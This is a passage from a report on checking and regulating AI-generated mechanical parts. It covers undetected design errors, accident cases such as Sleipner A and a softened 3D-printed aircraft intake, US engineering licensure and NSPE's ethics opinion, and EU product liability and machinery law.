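| Wall too thin to make | may show in the preview | usually caught | caught if the wall comes out missing or damaged | caught | caught only if it affects the fit |
| Open mesh | usually caught or repaired | usually caught | may expose a bad repair | exposes a bad repair | caught only if it affects the fit |
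| Wrong pitch circle | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Wrong material | missed | missed | missed if the order names the same material | caught if someone checks the material | missed |
| Underestimated load | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |

An underestimated load goes undetected through manufacture and inspection because drawings usually give the sizes and material of a part but not the load used to choose them. Finding the error takes a separate calculation or a test with the real load.

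Research on 3D printing has a similar gap. Du and colleagues point out that the usual test objects combine overhangs, thin walls and other difficult features in one model with no stated purpose.

### Inspection against a wrong model

A finished part can differ from what the user needs for two reasons:

total error = (part − model) + (model − need)

Suppose a machine shop drills the cover and its pitch circle measures 62.03 mm. The part is within 0.03 mm of the model, but the model is off by 2 mm from what the user needs. Inspection against the model detects only the 0.03 mm difference, so the cover passes. A more accurate drill or a better measuring instrument would make the inspection result look better, but the 2 mm error would remain.

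Measuring machines often take their target dimensions directly from the CAD model. This avoids typing errors, but it also copies the 62 mm into the inspection.

A separate drawing helps only if its 60 mm comes from a source other than the faulty model. CAD programs normally take a drawing's dimensions from the model, so a non-expert who asks the assistant for a drawing to send to the shop would probably get one that shows 62 mm. An older drawing of the housing, or even a note with the order asking for six holes on a 60 mm circle, would give the inspector an independent dimension to check the part against.

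Trial assembly compares the part with the object it has to fit, so it can also reveal that the user asked for a 60 mm circle when the housing's threaded holes lie on a 62 mm circle. A drawing based on the user's number would contain the same error.

Software can do part of this before anyone makes the parts. *ASSEMCAD* (2026) describes a system that generates assemblies from text and lists its recurring errors. In one, the shape meant to cut a hole in an arm pointed the wrong way and missed. The arm still looked like a solid part, but its axle ran through solid material. An 8 mm axle through an arm 10 mm thick would overlap it by about 500 mm³, which is easy to detect.

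A digital trial depends on the model of the other part, though. If the assistant also draws the housing with its threads on a 62 mm circle, the two parts fit on screen. *ASSEMCAD* lists cases in which the language model chose the wrong kind of component, and the part couldn't do its job even though its geometry was correct.

### Reported failures involving AI

There seems to be no well-documented case of an injury or serious loss caused by a part that an AI design assistant generated. The closest reports concern other uses of AI or much smaller losses.

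The best-known case is Ford's. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, admits in Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* that the company mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality product from its design requirements. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) links AI quality control to 94 recalls and gives the number of rehired engineers as 350.

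That page also lists 11 news articles, each with an AI-written verdict. Seven verdicts classify the events as actual harm involving AI, and four as background information. None traces a failed component to an AI-generated design, so the case is better evidence about the value of experienced engineers than about design assistants.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has a page for incidents in which engineers used an AI system. It lists one case, in which an expert hired by 3M reportedly submitted a largely ChatGPT-generated analysis of the accident in a lawsuit over an explosion. The page lists no cases in which AI was used to design a part.

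Fabbaloo's *Makerworld Introduces New Image Requirement to Address Misleading AI-Generated Model Listings* describes people who generate a picture, turn it into a 3D model and upload the model with the original picture, even if the two don't match. The article's writer was misled by such a listing. Printables, another model-sharing site, requires people to label AI-generated models. For most hobbyists, the loss is presumably only a failed print.

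Warnings from companies don't provide the missing evidence. In *Why Text-to-Geometry AI Keeps Failing on Simple Parts*, written for the engineering software vendor Leo AI, Farid (2026) says that wrong geometry can pass review and fail months later. This is plausible, but Farid cites no actual case.

AI-designed parts did fairly well in one demanding trial. In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Code to design, simulation and slicing software and used it to develop four high-power rockets. They printed the parts, checked the rockets by hand and launched them. All four flew stably, and two were fit to fly again afterwards. Altitude readings, available from only some flights, were 80% of the predicted height. The researchers treat this as good agreement, but an error of that size in a predicted load could use up much of a part's safety margin.

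The rockets also show why designers need to measure real parts. A rocket's stability depends on the distance between its centre of gravity and the point where the air forces balance. Pak and colleagues aim for a distance of 1.00 to 1.25 times the body's diameter. On a body 100 mm across, that leaves a range of only 25 mm, and a few heavy parts near the tail could use it up. The team's software therefore updates the design with weight estimates from the slicer, and people can later enter the weights of the finished parts. Three team members flew the rockets and belong to a rocketry association, so the launches are weak evidence of what non-experts could do alone.

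### A plastic air intake that softened

An accident with no reported link to AI shows how the wrong material can get past several checks. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) investigated the loss of a Cozy Mk IV, a small kit-built aircraft.

A previous owner had replaced the fuel system and fitted a 3D-printed plastic elbow, bought at an American airshow, to carry air to the engine. He understood from the vendor that it was made of carbon-fibre ABS plastic and would begin to soften at 105°C. The aircraft's plans described an elbow made from glass fibre and epoxy, which softens at 84°C, so the printed elbow seemed more heat-resistant than the original.

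The owner's comparison was sensible, but the 105°C figure was wrong for this part. After the accident, two samples from the elbow softened at 52.8°C and 54.0°C. The printed elbow also lacked the aluminium tube shown at the inlet in the plans. The tube would have helped the elbow keep its shape in the heat.

The elbow fitted, so the problem wasn't found during assembly. The Light Aircraft Association (LAA), which oversees the airworthiness of many British kit-built aircraft, reviewed the new fuel system, but its engineers didn't know about the elbow because the owner's parts list left it out. They approved the system in 2022 after flight tests, and it ran for a total of 37 hours before the accident.

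On 18 March 2025, a pilot approaching Gloucestershire Airport advanced the throttle at a height of about 500 feet and found that the engine had lost all power. An elbow in the engine's air intake had softened and collapsed, cutting off most of the air. The aircraft landed short of the runway and hit an antenna. The pilot suffered minor injuries, and the aircraft was destroyed.

AAIB investigators think the aircraft's airbrake may have drawn hot air over the elbow during the approach. If so, the part may have been in its worst conditions only when the engine was hot and the airbrake was extended. Heating a sample before installation would have revealed the problem with the material. A complete parts list might also have revealed it, but only if someone had questioned the 105°C figure.

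### The loss of Sleipner A

The Sleipner A gas platform is a well-known example of a structural failure linked to a faulty simulation. Its concrete base was 110 m high and consisted of 24 hollow cells. On 23 August 1991, a wall gave way while workers were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to attach the deck. The base sank within 18 minutes.

*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes an analysis that two of the group carried out for the firm that designed the base. The wall stood beside one of the small triangular spaces between the cells. These spaces filled with water as the base went down. The wall had to resist shear, forces that push its neighbouring sections in opposite directions.

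The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 elements for their finite element analysis. *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports the owner's finding that the calculated shear forces in this area were only 53% of the correct values. An error of that size makes a wall on the verge of failure appear to have a safety factor of about 1.9. The misplaced plant on the wall arm caused an error of about the same size.

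The design also had problems beyond the simulation. Collins and colleagues found that the method used to calculate the wall's strength overestimated it, predicting failure at a water depth of 120 m. The wall also had too little steel reinforcement. The owner's investigators concluded that the design would have been unsound even with the correct forces, because the joint between the walls needed its own analysis. Ivar (1997) likewise attributes the accident to a combination of inaccurate analysis and poor reinforcement.

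Software tested several thousand places in the structure under several hundred combinations of loads, and engineers could then check by hand the places it listed as critical. But the software underestimated the force on the wall and overestimated its strength, so it didn't list the wall. The formal quality checks also missed the error.

The wall failed under water pressure at a depth of about 65 m, roughly 5 m short of the planned depth. A more careful simulation after the accident predicted failure at 62 m, according to an account from SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that advised the investigation. Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the builder also tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause.

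The total loss was about $700 million. Engineers designed the replacement using an earlier generation's hand-calculation methods instead of waiting for corrected software, and joined it to its deck in 1993. Collins and colleagues recommend simple hand calculations as a check on any computer result, however complex the structure.

### Why cases don't give a failure rate

Both accidents show how an error can pass a series of checks, but not how often this happens. A failure rate needs two numbers:

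failure rate = parts that failed / parts in use

Public reports cover only some of the failures, and nobody knows how many generated parts are in use. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduces the AI Incident Database, similarly acknowledges that a collection of incidents makes it difficult to show how their rate changes over time, even for a subject such as policing.

To find out whether AI makes failures more common, researchers would have to compare generated parts with human-designed parts that do similar jobs. They would also need to know how each failed part was designed, which accident investigators may not be able to tell them. For the air intake, investigators could not determine the exact material, and their report doesn't identify the designer or the software.

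The lack of known serious accidents is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If researchers tracked 1,000 generated parts and none failed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. That rate might be acceptable for replacement caps, but not for brake parts.

### What a prototype can miss

People can often find errors of fit cheaply by making a prototype, as the hobbyists' reprints showed. Even someone ordering the cover in metal could print a plastic copy first.

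The argument is weaker if the first piece is expensive, as the base of Sleipner A was, or if a part fails only after long use or under conditions that don't occur on the first day.

| Example | What a successful first use shows | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle light bracket | it survives one ride | repeated vibration slowly grows a crack (fatigue) |
| Phone holder for a car | it holds the phone on a cool day | the plastic softens in the sun |
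| Plastic shelf hook | it holds the bag today | it slowly sags under a constant weight (creep) |
| Safety catch | it closes properly | it breaks when it first has to stop a fall |
| Cutting disk for a lawnmower | it turns smoothly at low speed | it breaks at full speed |

A low-speed trial is a particularly poor test of the disk, because the stress from spinning rises with the square of the speed. At half speed, the disk carries only a quarter of its full-speed stress.

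A part that carries its normal load can also fail under a rare one. The 4 mm aluminium arm holds its plant, but if someone pulls down on the same spot with another 100 N, the stress doubles to 376 MPa and the arm bends permanently. A 5 mm arm would not bend permanently, because the stress would be 240 MPa.

Dropping an object is another rare load. Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues (2025), in *MechStyle*, used AI to restyle 30 popular models for 3D printing in six ways, for example to look like brick or crochet. All the originals were strong enough in a simulated drop, but only 46 of the 180 restyled versions were. A pen holder in the brick style reached four times the stress at which its plastic yields. The researchers did not break any printed objects in this test. A weakness like the pen holder's could go unnoticed for years if nobody dropped it.

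A more useful test exposes the part to conditions somewhat worse than the worst it will meet in use. The user could hang 20 kg from the wall arm, with nobody standing underneath, or heat a sample of the plastic before using the part near an engine. Du and colleagues ran a heat test like this on their car part. Such tests cost little, but the user has to know which conditions matter.

Fatigue is harder to test at home. A bracket loaded once a second would take almost 28 hours to reach 100,000 cycles, and many parts have to survive far more than that.

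## Who must approve a generated design

An engineer would probably think of fatigue before approving a bracket, but for most parts no law requires an engineer to see the design. The main exceptions are buildings and public works, where the rules set a high standard for what approval involves.

### Responsible charge and the engineer's seal

US states license engineers, and a licensed engineer must be in "responsible charge" of any work they approve. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, gives the usual definition in *Responsible Charge* as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. This definition comes from a model law for the states.

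Some states define what it means for an engineer to be in "responsible charge" of a design. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists the acts that show it, such as choosing the method, setting quality controls, talking to clients, reviewing calculations and correcting errors. The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work. Under *Section 6703* of the California Business and Professions Code, the phrase doesn't refer to financial liability, so being in charge of a design doesn't by itself determine who pays if it fails.

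Engineers confirm their responsibility for a design by stamping the drawings with a personal seal. Local authorities usually want sealed structural drawings before they permit a large building. According to CSI (2024), state laws typically require seals only on certain documents, but they require a licensed professional to be in charge of all the design work the laws cover. For example, an engineer may have to be in charge of an early sketch even if it doesn't need a seal.

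According to NSPE, reviewing finished drawings is not enough to put an engineer in responsible charge; the engineer must also have taken part in the design. North Carolina's licensing board (NCBELS) also forbids engineers to seal work they did not control, according to its *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024).

An engineer paid to stamp a roof bracket that someone designed with an AI assistant would first have to recheck the loads, question the design and take control of it. That might cost nearly as much as starting again.

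### The industrial exemption

A furniture company that makes the same bracket for shelves usually doesn't need a licensed engineer. Maryland's definition of engineering practice, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes designing machines and equipment. But according to PocketLaw, the state exempts a manufacturing company's officers and employees from needing a licence to practise engineering when they work on the company's own products. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts 53 US states and territories with some kind of exemption.

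Because of this industrial exemption, Maryland's licensing law lets a company decide who approves a generated part. The company may have strict internal reviews or let a marketing employee with an AI assistant send a file to the factory.

The exemption for employees working on an employer's products would not cover a freelancer who uses an assistant to design machine parts for paying clients. The freelancer could be practising engineering without a licence, depending on how the state defines engineering services. A person who designs a hook for their own hallway has no client and is very unlikely to need a licence.

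Engineers disagree about the exemption. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* calls on states to abolish it wherever the work could affect public safety, although it accepts that a licence doesn't guarantee safety. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2014) supported the exemption but said it would reconsider if nearly all licensing boards made it easier for engineers to work across state lines and agreed on similar continuing training requirements. It also wanted any change to protect the jobs of engineers already in the profession.

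According to a critique in Machine Design, the engineering community is one of three forces that keep the licensing exemptions in place. Ending the exemptions would be very difficult in practice because, as NSPE acknowledges, employers do not encourage most engineers in manufacturing to get a licence. The change would also affect far more human-designed parts than generated ones.

European Union product law instead places duties on the manufacturer of a product, whatever the qualifications of the person who designed it. The manufacturer of a machine must assess its safety and declare that it complies with EU law. An ordinary consumer part needs no licensed engineer's seal in either system.

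### An engineer who checked the plans too quickly

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a case considered by NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, is closely related to the problem of undetected errors. An experienced, licensed environmental engineer has to write a report on a contaminant and prepare plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to check the engineer's drafts has retired, so the engineer uses AI for both the report and the design documents.

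The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments for the site, even though the drafting tool was new to the market and the engineer had never used it. The client then found that some dimensions didn't line up and that the plans lacked safety features required by local regulations.

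The board reached a separate conclusion on each question:

- **The report:** using AI was partly ethical. The engineer was competent and checked the text, but had put the client's private information into an open AI system without permission and left out necessary citations.
- **The plans:** using the drafting tool was acceptable in itself. Failing to maintain responsible charge over its output before sealing the plans and handing them over was unethical.
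- **Disclosure:** the engineer had no general duty to tell the client about the AI, unless their contract required it. The board still recommends considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

The last conclusion is in tension with the board's own discussion, in which the board treats the AI's contribution as substantial enough to warrant disclosure under the ethics code.

Adequate review of the plans would have started before the software produced anything. The board compares AI to an engineering intern: the engineer sets the guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations, makes sure they understand the results, and accepts the design only if it meets their own and the profession's standards. AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

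The board did not say which dimensions the engineer should have measured. For the bolted cover from the opening example, its standard would mean locating the housing's threads before the assistant draws anything, then measuring the pitch circle in the finished model. A quick look at the picture would be the cursory review the board criticised.

This ethics opinion gives reason to doubt that a qualified person's name on a design is sufficient protection. The engineer was qualified, but the client noticed the errors, and a non-expert client might have missed them. The opinion is not a court judgment, however, and it concerns groundwater works rather than consumer parts.

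Regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI. In a policy advisory, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors describes AI software as a tool available to both engineers and the public. State engineering law does not directly ban the software, and the board is still monitoring the subject. The advisory starts from much the same position as NSPE, that engineers may use the software.

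### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a design. It applies to products that first reach the market, or enter service, from 9 December 2026.

The directive originally covered products marketed after 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed this to after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products marketed earlier stay under the previous rules.

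The law firm found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the Directive into national law. Germany published its law on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), but by 4 December the Austrian government had not yet put a bill to parliament. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so people in countries without such a law may have to rely on older rules for a while.

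The Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It also covers digital manufacturing files, which contain the information a machine needs to produce an object automatically. One example in its introductory notes is a defective CAD file used to 3D-print an item that causes harm. This example suggests that STL files are covered, even though a slicer must process them before they can control a printer.

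Commercial activity is the main dividing line:

| Situation | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| A hobbyist prints a hook for their own home | not liable, because nothing reached the market or entered commercial service |
| A hobbyist shares a file free of charge, with no business purpose | probably not liable |
| A company gives away a file to promote its business | can be liable, even though the file was free |
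| A small seller sells printed brackets or the files for them | can be liable as the manufacturer |
| A company sells an AI design assistant | can be liable for defects in the software |
| Volunteers release an open-source connector outside any business | not covered |

The definition of a manufacturer includes people who make things for their own use, but a manufacturer is not liable if they show that they neither marketed the product nor put it into commercial service. A guest injured by a hook that a hobbyist made might still have a claim under national negligence law. The exemption is less clear for people who earn money or rewards from downloads, because their hobby may have become a commercial activity.

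Sellers are not exempt because they are small or lack engineering training. Blaming the assistant would not help much either, because the seller owes the injured person the same amount even if a third party contributed to the harm. The law allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it would hardly apply to a fault that a caliper or a simple load test would reveal.

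The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if proof is excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. For a generated part, useful evidence might include the request, the script and any measurements the assistant made.

Compensation under the Directive covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover the defective product itself, such as a metal cover that doesn't fit its housing. If a shelf bracket breaks and the shelf smashes a television, the television may be covered.

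### When an assistant draws a dangerous part

The hardest case is a hobbyist injured by a part that a commercial assistant designed for them. The hobbyist can claim only if the software itself was defective, meaning it didn't provide the safety the public is entitled to expect. It is unclear how courts will apply that test to a wrong dimension or load.

A claimant could point to how the company presented the tool. Courts must consider a product's presentation, its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A company that markets an assistant to people who have never used CAD can reasonably expect some of them to print parts without recalculating the loads.

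The company could answer that it never knew what the part was for, or that the user supplied the wrong load. It could also note that the law excludes mere information and the source code of software. A CAD script returned by an assistant looks like source code, though it may contain everything needed to make the part. The user's negligence can also reduce or eliminate compensation.

Warnings are only a partial defence. They are part of how a product is presented, so they can affect what people are entitled to expect of it, but they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Autodesk's advice not to use its connector as a substitute for engineering judgment would therefore be relevant in a case but wouldn't necessarily decide it.

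### What vendors' terms can leave to the user

Contracts can make the user responsible for losses as well as for engineering judgment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example from banking, where JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

In the EU, a contract cannot exclude or cap liability to an injured person under the Directive, so a clause that makes the user responsible for all output would not block a valid injury claim. The clause could still matter if a batch of covers doesn't fit, because that loss is purely financial.

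It could also matter between businesses. A small seller that compensates a customer might try to recover the money from the company that made the assistant. The Directive lets one liable company pursue another under national law, but the contract between them may affect the outcome. Reed Smith advises companies to review these clauses before the new rules apply. A seller who reads only the assistant's marketing might not realize in time that the contract leaves them with the whole cost.

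### Machinery law

Machinery faces stricter rules than simple products such as coat hooks. The EU Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, a date still given in an official Northern Ireland Assembly note on a 2026 amendment. According to Baker McKenzie, machinery that reaches the market before then must comply with the 2006 directive.

European manufacturers had asked for more time to comply with one part of the Regulation. In January, CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) raised concerns about requirements for connected products. Those requirements matter for a networked milling machine but not for a plain steel part.

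The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It was meant to keep manufacturers of machines with built-in AI from having to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendment moved machinery to a different part of the EU's AI Act, where most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly.

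This change makes little difference to generated parts. A steel lug contains no AI, even if an assistant designed it, so it must meet the same safety requirements as a lug drawn by hand.

A person who changes a machine in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee counts as its manufacturer if the change affects the machine's compliance and either creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation* notes that this person must then carry out a full conformity assessment and apply a new CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the machine meets EU requirements. A workshop that adds a generated guard or lifting point to an old press could unexpectedly take on these duties.

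### Four ways to organise oversight

Existing rules leave a gap for functional parts that non-experts make for themselves or sell in small numbers. There are four main ways to fill it, and they can be combined.

A rule could require a qualified reviewer to approve every functional part. NSPE takes a similar position in its campaign against licensing exemptions, though that campaign concerns engineers rather than hobbyists. An engineer can notice a missing load or an unsuitable plastic that no geometry check would find. But at an assumed $150 an hour, a two-hour review would add $300 to the cost of a hook made from less than a dollar's worth of plastic. Few people would pay, and many would ignore the rule. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the groundwater plans and the experiment with the ship's engine bracket show.

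**Review could be scaled to the consequences of failure.** A user could approve a hook without help, while a part that might kill someone would need an engineer's approval. Licensing law already works roughly like this by concentrating on buildings and public works. Scaled review would cost much less than reviewing everything, but someone would have to define the categories and keep them up to date.

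The main objection is that the person who classifies the part may not understand the risk. A question such as "Could anyone be hurt if this breaks?" is easier to answer than one about stress, and most parents would answer it correctly for a child seat. Hidden dangers are harder to judge. The owner of the aircraft whose air intake softened had thought the part could withstand the heat.

**Technical limits in the tool.** A company could make its assistant measure every part before calling it finished, refuse certain safety-critical requests, or restrict them to engineer-approved templates. These limits work at any hour and don't depend on the user's diligence. Measuring takes little effort, as the experiment with completion claims showed. Building good templates takes much more, and strict refusals would also block engineers with legitimate work.

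The software can judge a part's purpose only from what the user tells it, since a lifting lug and a garden gate sign, for example, are both plates with a hole. A user who is refused can describe the lug as a sign or switch to an open-source tool without limits. These measures are therefore better at preventing honest mistakes than at stopping a determined user.

**Relying on liability** leaves people free to design what they like and makes businesses pay for the harm their defective products cause. It gives software companies and sellers a reason to find cheap precautions that a regulator might not think of. Its drawbacks include the expense of insurance and legal disputes, and the loss of products that cautious companies decide not to offer.

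But compensation comes after the injury, and it may not come at all if a small seller has no money or insurance. A hobbyist who designs and uses a part at home has nobody to claim from unless the software was defective. The law may also be slow to answer the open questions about AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left after the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to revive such rules.

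### A coat hook, a child-seat bracket and a lifting lug

The table shows how review scaled to the consequences would work for three generated parts. The first five rows are proposals, with loads chosen for illustration. The last two rows cover legal duties.

| | Coat hook | Bicycle child-seat bracket | Lifting lug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification (proposal) | 5 kg of coats, indoor use, screw positions | weight of child and seat, exact frame and seat, bumps, weather, service life | rated load, directions of pull, steel grade, weld |
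| Measurements (proposal) | screw spacing, thickness of the arm | every surface and hole that meets the frame or seat, on the finished part | plate thickness, hole diameter, distance from hole to edge, weld size |
| Calculation (proposal) | bending at the wall | largest load, fatigue, effect of a loose bolt | straight and sideways pulls on the plate, hole and weld |
| Physical test (proposal) | 10 kg for a week | repeated loading of a sample in a laboratory, then a search for cracks | a load above the rated one with nobody nearby, then inspection of the weld |
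| Reviewer (proposal) | the user | a mechanical engineer with experience of fatigue | an engineer involved from the start, and a qualified inspector |
| Duty when made for private use | no approval under the product laws described here | the same, but national traffic rules may apply | the same, but workplace rules apply if employees use it |
| Duty when sold in the EU | the seller must supply a safe product | the seller must supply a safe product | the maker must also follow machinery law if it is a lifting accessory |

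A non-expert can reasonably do the whole review of the hook. If its arm is 15 mm wide and 10 mm thick, and the coats hang 40 mm from the wall, the bending formula used earlier for the plant arm gives a stress of 8 MPa. Solid PLA breaks at roughly 50 MPa, but a print can be much weaker between its layers, so the user should print the hook on its side and then do the hanging test.

An engineer's review would cost far more than the hook is worth. A tool that lists the measured screw spacing beside the requested spacing would be more useful. Liability would matter only if someone sold the hook, or if defective software led to an injury.

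The child-seat bracket could look almost as simple. A 22 kg child in a 4 kg seat weighs about 255 N. If a bump briefly triples the load, the bracket has to carry 765 N, and a safety factor of 2 raises the design load to about 1,530 N. A hundred 5 km rides with a bump every 5 metres would load the bracket 100,000 times.

Hanging a heavy sack from the seat would test the bracket against one large bump but reveal little about fatigue. A parent without access to an engineer and a testing laboratory should buy the seat manufacturer's bracket instead. An assistant could recommend the manufacturer's bracket whenever a request mentions a child seat, and refuse to call its own design ready for use. Making the seller liable would encourage proper testing but would not warn a parent who makes a bracket at home.

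The table only proposes a reviewer, even for a seller. EU law requires the product to be safe but does not require an engineer to sign off on this bracket, and the US industrial exemption lets a manufacturer's own unlicensed employees design it.

The lug's safety can depend heavily on a load that the user never mentions. Someone might weld a steel plate 40 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with an 18 mm hole, to a machine to lift it. A straight pull of 4,900 N, the weight of 500 kg, causes an average stress of about 22 MPa in the steel on either side of the hole. If the same force pulls at 30° from straight, across the plate's thin direction and 50 mm above the weld, the bending stress at the base reaches 184 MPa, which reduces a large safety margin to a small one.

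An engineer would ask about the sling angle and calculate the stress in the weld. A tool could also ask about the angle, but it can't inspect the weld, and users could easily get around a refusal to draw the plate. Involving an engineer from the start is easiest to justify for this part.

The legal requirements depend on how the lug is sold or used. If a company sells it separately as a lifting accessory, EU machinery law requires a safety assessment, although the particular steps in the table remain proposals. If a workshop welds it to an existing machine, the workshop may legally become that machine's manufacturer. If the lug forms part of a building's structure in the US, a licensed engineer will probably have to take charge of the design and seal the drawings.
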